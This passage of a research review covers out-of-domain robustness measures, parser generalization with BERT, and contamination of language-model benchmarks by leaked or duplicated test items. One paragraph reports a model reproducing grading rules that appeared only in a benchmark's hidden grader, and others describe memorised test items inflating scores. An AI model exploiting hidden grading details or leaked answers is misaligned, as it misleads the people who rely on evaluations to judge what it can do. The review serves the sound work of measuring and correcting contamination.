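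Later results have been mixed. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists an average accuracy of 63.3 percent for ordinary training on five of the image collections, and between 60.9 and 63.6 percent for four special methods. But *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a method that averaged 65.4 percent on the coloured digits, against 52.7 for ordinary training. Nearly all of the gain came from the domain where colour misleads, in which accuracy rose from 21.1 to 59.9 percent. A changed objective can therefore work well when its assumptions match the problem, as they do in a dataset built around one misleading clue.

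Every such method must make an assumption about which patterns will carry over, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test that assumption in advance.

Developers who know the shortcut can train against it directly. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) first trains a model that sees only the second sentence of each pair, then gives less weight to examples that are easy for this model. Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 percentage points. The ordinary SNLI test is a poor measure of the benefit because systems that use the shortcut also score well on it.

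### Looking inside the system

Researchers have also begun to trace failures to what happens inside a network. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied networks that have a low average error but fail badly on particular inputs. It used an artificial task so that every correct intermediate step was known. In each round, a network received four entries that added amounts to five columns. A high total in the first column turned a hidden switch on, a low total turned it off, and a middling total left it unchanged. The network had to predict the probabilities of a low, middling or high total in the next round. These probabilities depended only on the switch.

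The networks learned only part of the arithmetic from training on these predictions. A simple classifier, given a trained network's internal state, could recover the first column's total in 97 to 98 percent of cases. It could recover the totals of the other four columns, which the task never used, in only 5 to 10 percent of cases, down from about 30 percent before the network was trained. The average prediction error was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences the worst predictions were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the switch being on and off.

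Tsiokos then checked every possible set of totals in three further networks. The networks put 473 sets in the wrong category, and 433 of these had a first-column total close to the boundary between two categories, although only about 4 percent of all sets do. Another experiment used networks that had also learned to output the totals. Feeding those totals into the prediction cut the errors in three training runs from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Both versions had the same training data, so missing data cannot explain the difference.

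Some failures remained even when Tsiokos supplied perfect totals, and others had no clear cause. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and whether language models fail the same way is untested.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the internal steps of a language model, Llama 3, could predict its errors. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two limits. Earlier research had identified the parts of the network that represent whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. To check an answer to a new question, they copied the values these parts took on that question into the model while it worked on questions it was known to answer correctly. If the output changed as the correct procedure required, they predicted that the new answer was right.

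One method of predicting a model's errors did better than the others tested, including the model's own confidence, in eight of ten out-of-domain settings. When researchers changed the dollar sign in a price task to another currency, the method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for confidence. But the method requires researchers to know what steps a correct solution takes. On a broad set of exam questions, the only known common step was choosing among the options. When researchers added distracting text to those questions, the method's advantage over confidence was much smaller, at 81 percent to 77.

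## Does accuracy rise more outside the training domain than inside it?

A new model may make fewer errors than an old one on both familiar and unfamiliar text. If scale cures brittleness, accuracy on unfamiliar text should rise more than expected from the gain on familiar text. If scale only hides brittleness, any extra gain should disappear once researchers count all of the model's training data as familiar. If systems rely on shortcuts, accuracy on familiar text can rise with little or no gain on unfamiliar text.

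Directly comparing the gains in accuracy inside and outside the training domain is misleading, because accuracy usually starts lower outside it. That leaves more room to rise, so accuracy can gain more points there even if the system is as brittle as before.

### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that allows for this. In the paper's example, model A has an accuracy of 80 percent in its own domain and 75 percent in a new one, and model B has 90 and 76 percent. B is slightly more accurate in the new domain, but it lost 14 points while A lost 5. To judge B's 76 percent, we need to know how other models that score 90 percent in their own domain do in the new one.

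Taori and colleagues therefore plot many ordinary models by their two accuracies and fit a line. Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below that line:

*effective robustness = out-of-domain accuracy − accuracy predicted from in-domain accuracy*

They fit the line to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, because accuracy cannot rise past 100 percent. Suppose moving to the new test halves the odds for ordinary models. Model A's 80 percent accuracy means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so its predicted accuracy is 66.7 percent. Its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. Model B's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, so its predicted accuracy is 81.8 percent and its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

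A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. If a change lowered model B's accuracy to 80 percent in-domain and 70 percent in the new domain, its effective robustness would rise to 3.3 points even though it did worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a change raises out-of-domain accuracy.

They applied the measure to 204 image classifiers, most of them trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the new tests was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. People do about equally well on both collections, but the ordinary classifiers all did worse on ImageNetV2, and their ImageNet accuracy predicted their ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust did not raise ImageNetV2 accuracy above what ImageNet accuracy predicted.

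The main exception was training on much more data, but the gains were small and uneven. A model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line for ImageNetV2. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.2 points below. Models that Taori and colleagues trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the line. More images of the same kind therefore improved both accuracies in the usual proportion.

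### Parsers with and without pre-training

For language, the closest comparison with Gildea's experiment is *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (2019). Fried, Kitaev and Klein trained four parsers on the Wall Street Journal and tested them, without further training, on the Brown corpus, biomedical text and web text. Two, Berkeley and BLLIP, were older statistical systems. The other two, In-Order and Chart, were neural networks, which have so many parameters that they might have fitted one newspaper's text too closely. The table shows F-scores, with the relative error increase in brackets.

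| Parser | Journal | Brown | Biomedical | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 90.1 | 84.6 (55%) | 79.1 (110%) | 77.4 (128%) |
| BLLIP | 91.5 | 85.9 (66%) | 79.6 (139%) | 79.9 (136%) |
| In-Order | 91.5 | 85.6 (69%) | 80.3 (131%) | 79.1 (145%) |
| Chart | 93.3 | 88.0 (78%) | 82.7 (157%) | 82.2 (164%) |

BLLIP, an older parser, and In-Order, a neural one, scored almost the same on the Journal and lost about the same amount elsewhere, so neural parsers were about as brittle as older ones. This was also true in Chinese, where an older parser's errors grew by 96 percent from newspaper text to broadcast conversation and a neural parser's grew by 98 percent. The Chart parser was the most accurate on all four English corpora, but its error also grew by the largest percentage.

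Fried and colleagues then added BERT, the language model from the experiments on shortcuts, to the two neural parsers. BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, which contain a great deal of English that the Journal lacks, so Fried and colleagues expected it to help most outside the Journal. The table shows the percentage of errors BERT removed.

| Test text | In-Order | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | 49.7 | 35.2 |
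| Brown | 55.0 | 42.3 |
| Web | 48.7 | 36.6 |
| Biomedical | 37.8 | 28.1 |

Pre-training greatly improved accuracy everywhere, but on average it didn't remove a larger share of errors outside the training domain than inside it. In Chinese, it removed 49.9 percent of the In-Order parser's errors on newspaper text and between 25.3 and 47.7 percent on other text. An older and weaker kind of pre-training, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, removed 7 to 8 percent of the errors on each of the four English corpora.

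BERT helped most on the Brown corpus, much of which is fiction, and least on biomedical text. Fried and colleagues suggest that the gain may depend on how closely a text resembles the corpus BERT was pretrained on. One would expect this if broad training works mainly through coverage. However, they also note that they fine-tuned BERT, along with the rest of the parser, on a fairly small amount of Journal text, which may have reduced its breadth.

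### Why the choice of measure matters

The In-Order parser's results on news and biomedical text can support opposite conclusions:

| | Without BERT | With BERT |
|---|---|---|
| F-score on news | 91.47 | 95.71 |
| F-score on biomedical text | 80.31 | 87.75 |
| Gap in points | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Biomedical error divided by news error | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The biomedical score rose by 7.4 points and the news score by 4.2, so the gap narrowed. But the error fell from 8.53 to 4.29 on news and from 19.69 to 12.25 on biomedical text, so the parser now makes almost three times as many errors on biomedical text as on news. If BERT had halved both errors, the gap would have shrunk to about 5.6 points, but the ratio between them would have stayed the same.

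Effective robustness gives another answer. Fried and colleagues did not calculate it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A line fitted to the log odds of the four parsers without pre-training predicts a biomedical F-score of about 86.0 for a parser that scores 95.71 on news, as the BERT parser did. Its actual biomedical score was nearly 2 points higher. By this standard BERT did help more outside the domain than expected, because earlier improvements in parsing had increased the error ratio even faster. But four parsers are too few for a reliable line, and the prediction extends it well past the best of them.

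The right measure depends on the question. As with Charniak's parser, the better choice for a biologist is the parser that scores higher on the new text, here the one with BERT, even though its error ratio is worse. An editor correcting the output by hand can use the gap in points to estimate how much extra work biomedical text will bring. To find out whether a new method improves accuracy outside the domain by more than its in-domain accuracy predicts, researchers need effective robustness and enough other systems to fit a good line. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists both the out-of-domain score and the gap among the measures in use, so two studies that use different measures can disagree about robustness even if their systems behave alike.

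The two neural parsers differ on a stricter measure, the share of sentences with an entirely correct tree. The Chart parser labels each stretch of words separately, while the In-Order parser uses the parts of the tree it has already built. With BERT, their F-scores were almost equal, but the In-Order parser got more whole sentences right in all nine English and Chinese corpora, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Its advantage appeared in phrases of more than about 30 or 40 words, whereas F-scores mostly reflect short phrases, which are by far the most common.

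This kind of built-in structure also helped slightly more outside the domain. The In-Order parser led by 0.07 F-score points on the Journal and by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the other English corpora, though it trailed on Chinese broadcast conversation. Neither design came close to removing the effect of the domain. Even with BERT, the In-Order parser got only 18 percent of biomedical sentences entirely right, compared with 57 percent of Journal sentences.

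### Evidence that pre-training helps more outside the domain

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pre-training. They compared models like BERT with older ones on tasks such as judging film reviews and rating how similar two sentences are. In one test, they trained models on image captions and tested them on a separate set of captions. An older network's score fell by more than 35 percent, while the score of RoBERTa, a model like BERT but pre-trained on a larger corpus, rose slightly.

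The film review test is the most useful one here. Models trained on long reviews by amateurs were tested on short reviews by critics. In-domain accuracy varied little from model to model, but accuracy on the critics' reviews varied a lot, and the pre-trained models did best. Higher in-domain accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference.

Another of their results is less convincing. A BERT model trained on inference questions based on telephone conversations scored 81.4 percent on other questions of that kind, 82.3 percent on questions based on letters and 80.8 percent on questions based on face-to-face conversations. All three sets came from MultiNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier could use the question writers' habits almost as well in new genres as in familiar ones. A stable score on MultiNLI may therefore come from relying on those habits across genres.

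Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and of a related model did not have smaller accuracy gaps between film review collections. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences between them was RoBERTa's larger and more varied corpus. But the quantity of text cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the older methods used word representations learned from about 840 billion words and word fragments, against roughly 3 billion for BERT. Their results suggest that pre-training and varied data improve robustness more than model size does.

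In *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022) tested parsers on more kinds of text. Linguistics students annotated 1,000 sentences from each of five genres: dialogues, online forums, legal decisions, literature and product reviews. In one literary sentence, a bulldog has a piece of pig's knuckle between its molars, "through which rabid scumspittle dribbles". The In-Order parser attached the quoted clause to the piece of knuckle instead of the molars.

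Yang and colleagues conclude that BERT makes parsers less sensitive to features that vary between domains. With BERT, scores across their test texts depended less on how far a text's word pairs and three-word sequences differed from the Journal's. But BERT did not consistently remove a larger share of errors outside news than on news. It removed 38.6 percent of the Chart parser's errors on news, and a larger share in six of ten other collections. For the In-Order parser, it removed 48.6 percent of errors on news, and a larger share in only three of the ten. The gains were largest for Brown and legal text and smallest for biomedical text. On product reviews, the In-Order parser with BERT still made 3.7 times as many errors as on news.

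They also found that the better parser on news was not always better elsewhere. Without BERT, the Chart parser scored 1.5 points higher than the In-Order parser on news but 1.3 points lower on telephone conversations.

### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues found their line with image classifiers and variants of ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to see how widely such lines occur. Their tests included satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. In many of these tests, in-domain accuracy predicted out-of-domain accuracy very closely. Old and simple methods fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Models trained longer, or on more data from the same source, moved along that line.

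The bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved gives no reason to expect this, since it allows two models with the same in-domain accuracy to differ greatly in a new domain. Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simplified case, in which a model separates two clouds of points with a straight boundary. In the new domain, the distance between the clouds is *α* times as large and their spread is *γ* times as large, and the clouds also shift in a random direction. If the points have many dimensions, the random shift hardly matters, and

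*z_out ≈ (α / γ) · z_in*

where *z* is accuracy converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50 percent corresponds to a *z* of 0, 84.1 percent to 1 and 97.7 percent to 2.

If *α*/*γ* = 0.7, a model with 84.1 percent accuracy in-domain has 75.8 percent in the new domain, and a model with 97.7 percent has 91.9 percent. The gap shrinks from 8.3 to 5.8 points, while out-of-domain error grows from 1.5 times in-domain error to about 3.5 times. The parser with BERT shows the same pattern, yet both models here are on the same line, and neither is more robust than the other. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that pre-training cured brittleness, and a higher error ratio is equally weak evidence that pre-training made it worse.

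The linear relation between accuracy inside and outside the training domain does not always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital. Models that were 95 percent accurate in-domain scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the new samples. The relation also weakened when they added random noise to small photographs. In-domain accuracy explained only 44 percent of the variation in scores on the noisy photographs, but 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

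Pre-training on ImageNet raised accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, but it changed the relation between the two only in some cases. Satellite models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies, while wildlife models moved to a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would help with a wildlife camera in an unfamiliar position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. If so, broad data improves robustness only when it includes the kind of variation found in the new domain.

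Under some conditions, models that are more accurate inside their training domain are less accurate outside it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the right answer. They also corrupted the training labels with a probability of 50 percent. Among networks that had learned to reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-domain accuracy went with lower out-of-domain accuracy. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean or the networks had not memorised all the wrong ones. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, adding more data raised in-domain accuracy and lowered accuracy elsewhere. Few real corpora have so many errors, so these results show that scale can make a shortcut more harmful, but not that it often does.

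In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) looked for a linear relationship between accuracy inside and outside the training domain in language tasks. They tested more than 350 models that answer questions about a passage, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The in-domain test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other tests included questions about news, films and medical articles. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD followed a single trend, whatever their architecture. Model size and two training methods designed to improve effective robustness made little difference to it.

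Models given only a few examples in the prompt, or none, were well above the trend. As researchers fine-tuned a GPT model on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, its effective robustness fell. But the best model with examples in the prompt did about as well on the other tests as the best fine-tuned model. Its effective robustness was higher because it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD, so this advantage is not strong evidence for general models, which do not need to specialise in one dataset.

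### CLIP and the choice of in-domain test

SQuAD was not really in-domain for a model that had never trained on it. The same problem affected CLIP, the most celebrated case of effective robustness. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions from the web, and it can classify a picture by choosing the category name that fits best, with no training on ImageNet. It did much better on unusual pictures than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, which researchers regarded as an unprecedented gain in robustness.

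Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how much CLIP's apparent robustness depended on using ImageNet as the in-domain test. They compared CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures with models trained on ImageNet. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-domain test, but the ranking reversed when the test was a sample of the captioned pictures. Each group did relatively badly on the other group's kind of training data, which lowered its predicted score in the new domain and made its actual score look high by comparison.

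Shi and colleagues therefore predicted out-of-domain accuracy by fitting a plane to both in-domain tests instead of a line to one. With this method, the average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on pictures from LAION, another web collection, fell from 6.0 points to 0.0. On a test of artworks and other renditions of objects, accuracy on one in-domain test had explained 22 percent of the variation between models, while accuracy on both explained 98 percent.

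Adding a second test is bound to improve the fit for the models used to fit the plane, so models left out of the fitting give stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues left out CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, and the average effective robustness of those models fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points with the second test. Two methods of modifying CLIP models kept gains of 3 to 5 points in some settings, but Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about them, because the methods may change what counts as the training data.

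CLIP is still usefully accurate on unusual pictures. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), models trained on images and text took 14 of the top 15 places for out-of-domain accuracy. The best reached 87 percent, while the best model trained on a large image collection without text reached 79 percent. This comparison suggests that language helps as well as the amount of data, but it doesn't adjust for in-domain accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on data like its training data accounts for nearly all of the apparent extra robustness. They add that a collection as large as LAION may already contain pictures like those in the out-of-domain tests. This fits the view that scale hides brittleness, though they did not measure how much of CLIP's success came from such pictures.

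### When the training data is most of the web

Recent measurements of language models mostly avoid the problem by treating the fine-tuning data as the training domain. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on 128 or fewer inference questions from either SNLI or MultiNLI. At many points during training, they tested each model on the same kind of questions and on seven other sets. They used the in-domain score to predict each of the other scores, then measured how far the model scored above or below each prediction. If robustness were a general property, a model that beat the prediction on one set would tend to beat it on the rest.

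They found no such pattern. Accuracy on two test sets could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and the relation did not become stronger in larger models. OPT with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0 percent on MultiNLI but 49.7 percent on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, where guessing gives 50 percent. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters did better on PAWS, at 69.6 percent, but worse on SciTail, a set based on science questions, where it scored 60.7 percent and OPT scored 76.8 percent. Averaging over many domains, as Awadalla and colleagues did, can hide such differences. The version published in 2026, also titled *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, covers a third family of models, SmolLM, and again reports no overall trend.

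These models are small by current standards because Boglioni and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger ones. They also could not tell whether the models had seen the test sets in pre-training. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* tested language models on medical and legal questions without fine-tuning them and found that more parameters did not always improve performance across domains.

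Other researchers define the training domain by date. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) counts news questions from 2023 as familiar to the models it tests, and questions from August to December 2025, after their training data ended, as out-of-distribution. The later questions are therefore very likely to be new to the models. But a model can't use general skill to work out who won a later election, so the test also records how often a model declines to answer.

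Researchers can also treat the usual form of a question as familiar and an altered form as unfamiliar. When Huang and colleagues added typing errors to questions about prices, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 96 to 80 percent. Typing errors are common on the web, so the altered questions differ more from the task's examples than from the pre-training corpus. A model can therefore be brittle even to errors that are common in its pre-training data.

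None of these definitions meets Shi and colleagues' standard of an in-domain test that matches all of the model's training data. Their method requires full knowledge of that data, which many companies keep private. Outsiders can still measure whether a new model does better than the last one on hospital notes or legal contracts, but they cannot calculate how much of the improvement to expect from gains on familiar material, because they do not know what was in the training data.

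## Are the test questions new to the systems being tested?

A test measures performance on unfamiliar material only if its questions are new to the system. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their equivalents in the training data. Language models are especially prone to it because researchers often publish tests and their answers on the web.

An exact copy repeats a test item word for word. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, includes one about fruit in a basket that misspells "example" as "examble". In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a model a different HumanEval problem. After answering it, the model also wrote out the fruit problem, including the misspelling.

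A paraphrase is the same problem in other words. For example, in one problem from the programming contest site Codeforces, two players take turns eating cakes. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a shorter description of the same game in the training data of the model Olmo 3.

A semantic duplicate contains the same problem as a test item, or its solution, in different words. Paraphrases are the simplest kind, but the subject can differ too. In one exercise, the task is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string, such as 1001000. In an Olmo 3 training example, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, the string becomes the list −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, and the answer to both problems is 4. A model that can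 solve the training example needs only this translation to solve the exercise.

### Screening for copies

Developers try to remove test items from their data before training. The usual method breaks each test item into overlapping sequences of words, often 13 words long, and looks for training documents that contain any of them. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching strings of 50 characters instead. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published procedures for nine models or model families. Every method the developers named compares strings of text. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions comparing meanings, and it gives no details.

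A paraphrase that changes every tenth word has no 13-word sequence in common with the original, so this screening misses it. Matching shorter sequences would catch more paraphrases but also flag harmless text that shares common phrases. No sequence length would catch a translation. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and Olmo 3's training data include the same exercise in Chinese. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussions of a question and synthetic data based on it can remain after developers remove the question itself.

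Spiesberger and colleagues ran several screening methods on the semantic duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates or 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates, and together they removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent. Olmo's developers had already screened their data, which may have removed the copies that are easiest to catch. But many of the remaining duplicates were hard to detect by comparing words. In 63 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the method of solution.

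### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets.

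Two texts can be close in this sense and still pose different problems, so Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, classified each pair as a semantic duplicate or not. To check it, the researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves. The model accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs they had labelled as the same problem and at most 5.5 percent of those they had labelled as not duplicates. It missed 30 percent of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted.

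The search found duplicates for 75.9 percent of the Codeforces problems and for every MBPP exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since the judge missed some duplicates and they did not search most of the pre-training data. The figures could also be too high, because one wrongly accepted pair among hundreds is enough to count a problem as duplicated. This matters little for MBPP, since the closest match was a duplicate for about 90 percent of the exercises. For Codeforces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28 percent, so the 75.9 percent figure depends more on the judge's accuracy. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

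The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

### Training on half of a test

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split several tests in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves.

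The researchers used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, one of the tests. Each is a long story generated from a tree of facts, and the reader must decide which of two suspects is guilty. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing clues that did not affect the answer. They trained Olmo on worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each half and on a related test. MuSR is paired with TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, and MBPP with HumanEval. The semantic duplicates in the MuSR row are new stories based on unchanged trees.

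| Test | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both seen and unseen stories, but it did not rise on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain on unseen items of one benchmark but not on other benchmarks of the same skill. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy from 36.9 percent to 48.4 percent on the seen half and 43.4 percent on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates barely helped there, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

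The evidence that these gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Random guessing scores about 24 percent on TrueDetective, so the puzzles may have been too hard for Olmo to show any improvement. The comparison test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP and HumanEval were the best-matched pair, since both test the writing of short Python programs, and the gain from semantic duplicates did carry over in that pair.

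The gain on unseen MuSR stories could also come from practice on similar mysteries. The training stories duplicated only the seen half, so for the unseen half they were just more mysteries of the same type. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on the texts in its corpus that were closest to MuSR but not duplicates, and accuracy barely changed. However, the corpus contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery, so this test cannot separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practice. In either case, MuSR had become an in-domain test for the fine-tuned model.

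### A more realistic dose

Real training data contain far fewer duplicates than these fine-tuning sets. Among the closest 0.1 percent of matches to MBPP exercises, about 40 percent were duplicates, which suggests that each exercise has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples (0.001 × 0.4). Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 stories into a set of 10,000 training examples. They compared models trained on this set with models trained on 10,000 examples without duplicates. The table shows accuracy on the unseen stories after ten passes through the data.

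| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 |

The duplicates added 10 to 11 points. The Olmo result is the least certain, because there was no gain after five passes and about half of the later gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse. The duplication rate is also only partly realistic, because it comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many duplicates, while Olmo's own data had none for MuSR. All 125 stories also had duplicates at once, so the duplicates made up 5 percent of the training set.

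The models were small, and the duplicates were in their fine-tuning data. The effect could differ in a much larger model whose pre-training data contains them. Spiesberger and colleagues caution that their results mean that benchmark gains are harder to interpret, "not that they are illusory".

### How many copies it takes

Exact copies are easier to study because researchers can plant a known number of them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained with up to ten copies scored about as badly as those trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

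When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to almost zero. These models had memorised solutions, whereas the models in the MuSR experiment improved on stories they had not seen. A likely reason for the difference is that Schaeffer and colleagues' models, which had at most 344 million parameters, could solve almost no MATH problems without training on copies of them, so they had little skill for the copies to improve.

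Randomness in word choice also disrupted memorised solutions. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution, and such an error is more likely in a long solution. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of having copies of the test questions in the training data.

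Qin and colleagues looked for exact copies of test questions in four much newer models, using versions that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave the models questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after answering. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval with the reference solutions, and 85 percent of a set of science questions with the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and none of the science questions.

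Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The averages of DeepSeek's model and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base fell by only 1.5 and 1.3 points. Contamination can therefore change a ranking, but at least two strong models owed little of their scores to items they could reproduce. The correction may be too harsh, because a model might have solved some of the reproduced items anyway, but it also misses paraphrases and other semantic duplicates, as well as copies that a model has memorised but does not write out.

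Models can also learn a test's grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the permitted range of each voice, which appeared only in the hidden grading program. An automatic judge found apparent cases like this in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the previous version of the model. General knowledge could account for some of these cases, but it would not easily explain the large increase.

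### Correcting a score with planted items

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test items to their training data. A language model tends to assign unusually high probability to text it has memorised. By comparing the probabilities it assigns to the added items and to items kept out of training, a developer can learn to estimate from any other item's probability whether the model has memorised it.

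Their most complete method also uses a second language model to judge how hard each item is. For each item, let *p* be the estimated probability that the first model has memorised it, *c* the probability that it would have answered correctly without having seen it, and *y* its actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not). The corrected score is the average over all items of

*p · c + (1 − p) · y*

If a model answers a hard question correctly when *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.4, the question contributes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 to the total instead of 1. If the model has almost certainly not seen the question, *p* is close to 0 and the actual result counts nearly in full.

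Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters, trained in the same way except that test items were added to one model's data. The score of the model trained without those items served as the correct value. The table shows the typical error in points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, when 30 percent of the questions were contaminated.

| Contamination | Uncorrected error | Corrected error |
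|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 copies, easy questions only | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256 copies, hard questions only | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction worked well when contamination was heavy and spread at random. It did harm when only easy questions had leaked, because the model would have answered most of those correctly anyway. A simpler version, which only gives less weight to items the model has probably memorised, needed as few as ten planted items, while estimating *c* well took several hundred.

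The experiment covered only exact copies. Wei and colleagues also assume that if planted items improve a model's answers to other questions, the improvement is genuine generalization and needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues treat the same kind of improvement as a distortion. The improvement should count if the score is used to forecast performance on more questions like MMLU's, but it is misleading if people read the score as a measure of general reasoning.

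### Freshly written questions

Another way to avoid contamination is to write new questions. An early example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. A model that had memorized the old problems should do worse on the new ones. Several families of models did, but the leading models' scores dropped only slightly.

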